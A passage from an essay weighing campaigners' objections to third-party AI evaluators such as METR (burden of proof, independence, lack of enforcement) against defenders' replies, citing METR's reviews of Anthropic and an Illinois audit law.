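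The campaigners also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on outsiders, because developers carry on until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the campaigners argue that developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue. Evaluators admit that their tests can't prove a model safe.

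Finally, the campaigners doubt that evaluators are free to speak. They point to evaluators' many staff who used to work for developers, and say insiders have told them that an evaluator would lose its access if it publicly criticised a developer.

Defenders of evaluation reply that laws and tests have to develop together. Legislators are more willing to require an audit if competent auditors already exist, and several laws on advanced AI have passed since evaluators began their work. The defenders add that evaluators didn't create the burden of proof, since in countries such as the US and Britain an activity is legal until someone persuades legislators to restrict it. They also consider shared employers and friendships weak evidence of bias, since financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason that evaluators hire from developers. They would rather critics identified specific decisions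 that an evaluator got wrong. The campaigners answer that these ties are still evidence, and that outsiders need to use it because pressure rarely leaves a written record.

Evaluators can also make people complacent by reporting that models can't yet do something terrible. But Thezvi observed that the November assessment had the opposite effect, persuading many readers to expect powerful AI sooner.

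METR's record also counts against the strongest version of the claim about access, since an evaluator can evidently publish unwelcome conclusions and be invited back. METR criticised Anthropic in May, and Anthropic then gave it more internal data than METR had expected. But one developer's tolerance doesn't prove much about the others, and METR's remark about the risks of criticising redactions suggests that evaluators do have an incentive to soften their criticism.

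The campaigners have a stronger case about consequences. METR's May review seems to have led Anthropic to revise a document, and its work on monitoring led Anthropic to fix some weaknesses. But neither autumn review required Anthropic to slow down or change anything, and McCandlish could welcome METR's findings while keeping most of the evidence private. New laws only partly address this objection. Under the Illinois law, an auditor can report that a developer broke its own safety rules but can't stop the developer from releasing the model.
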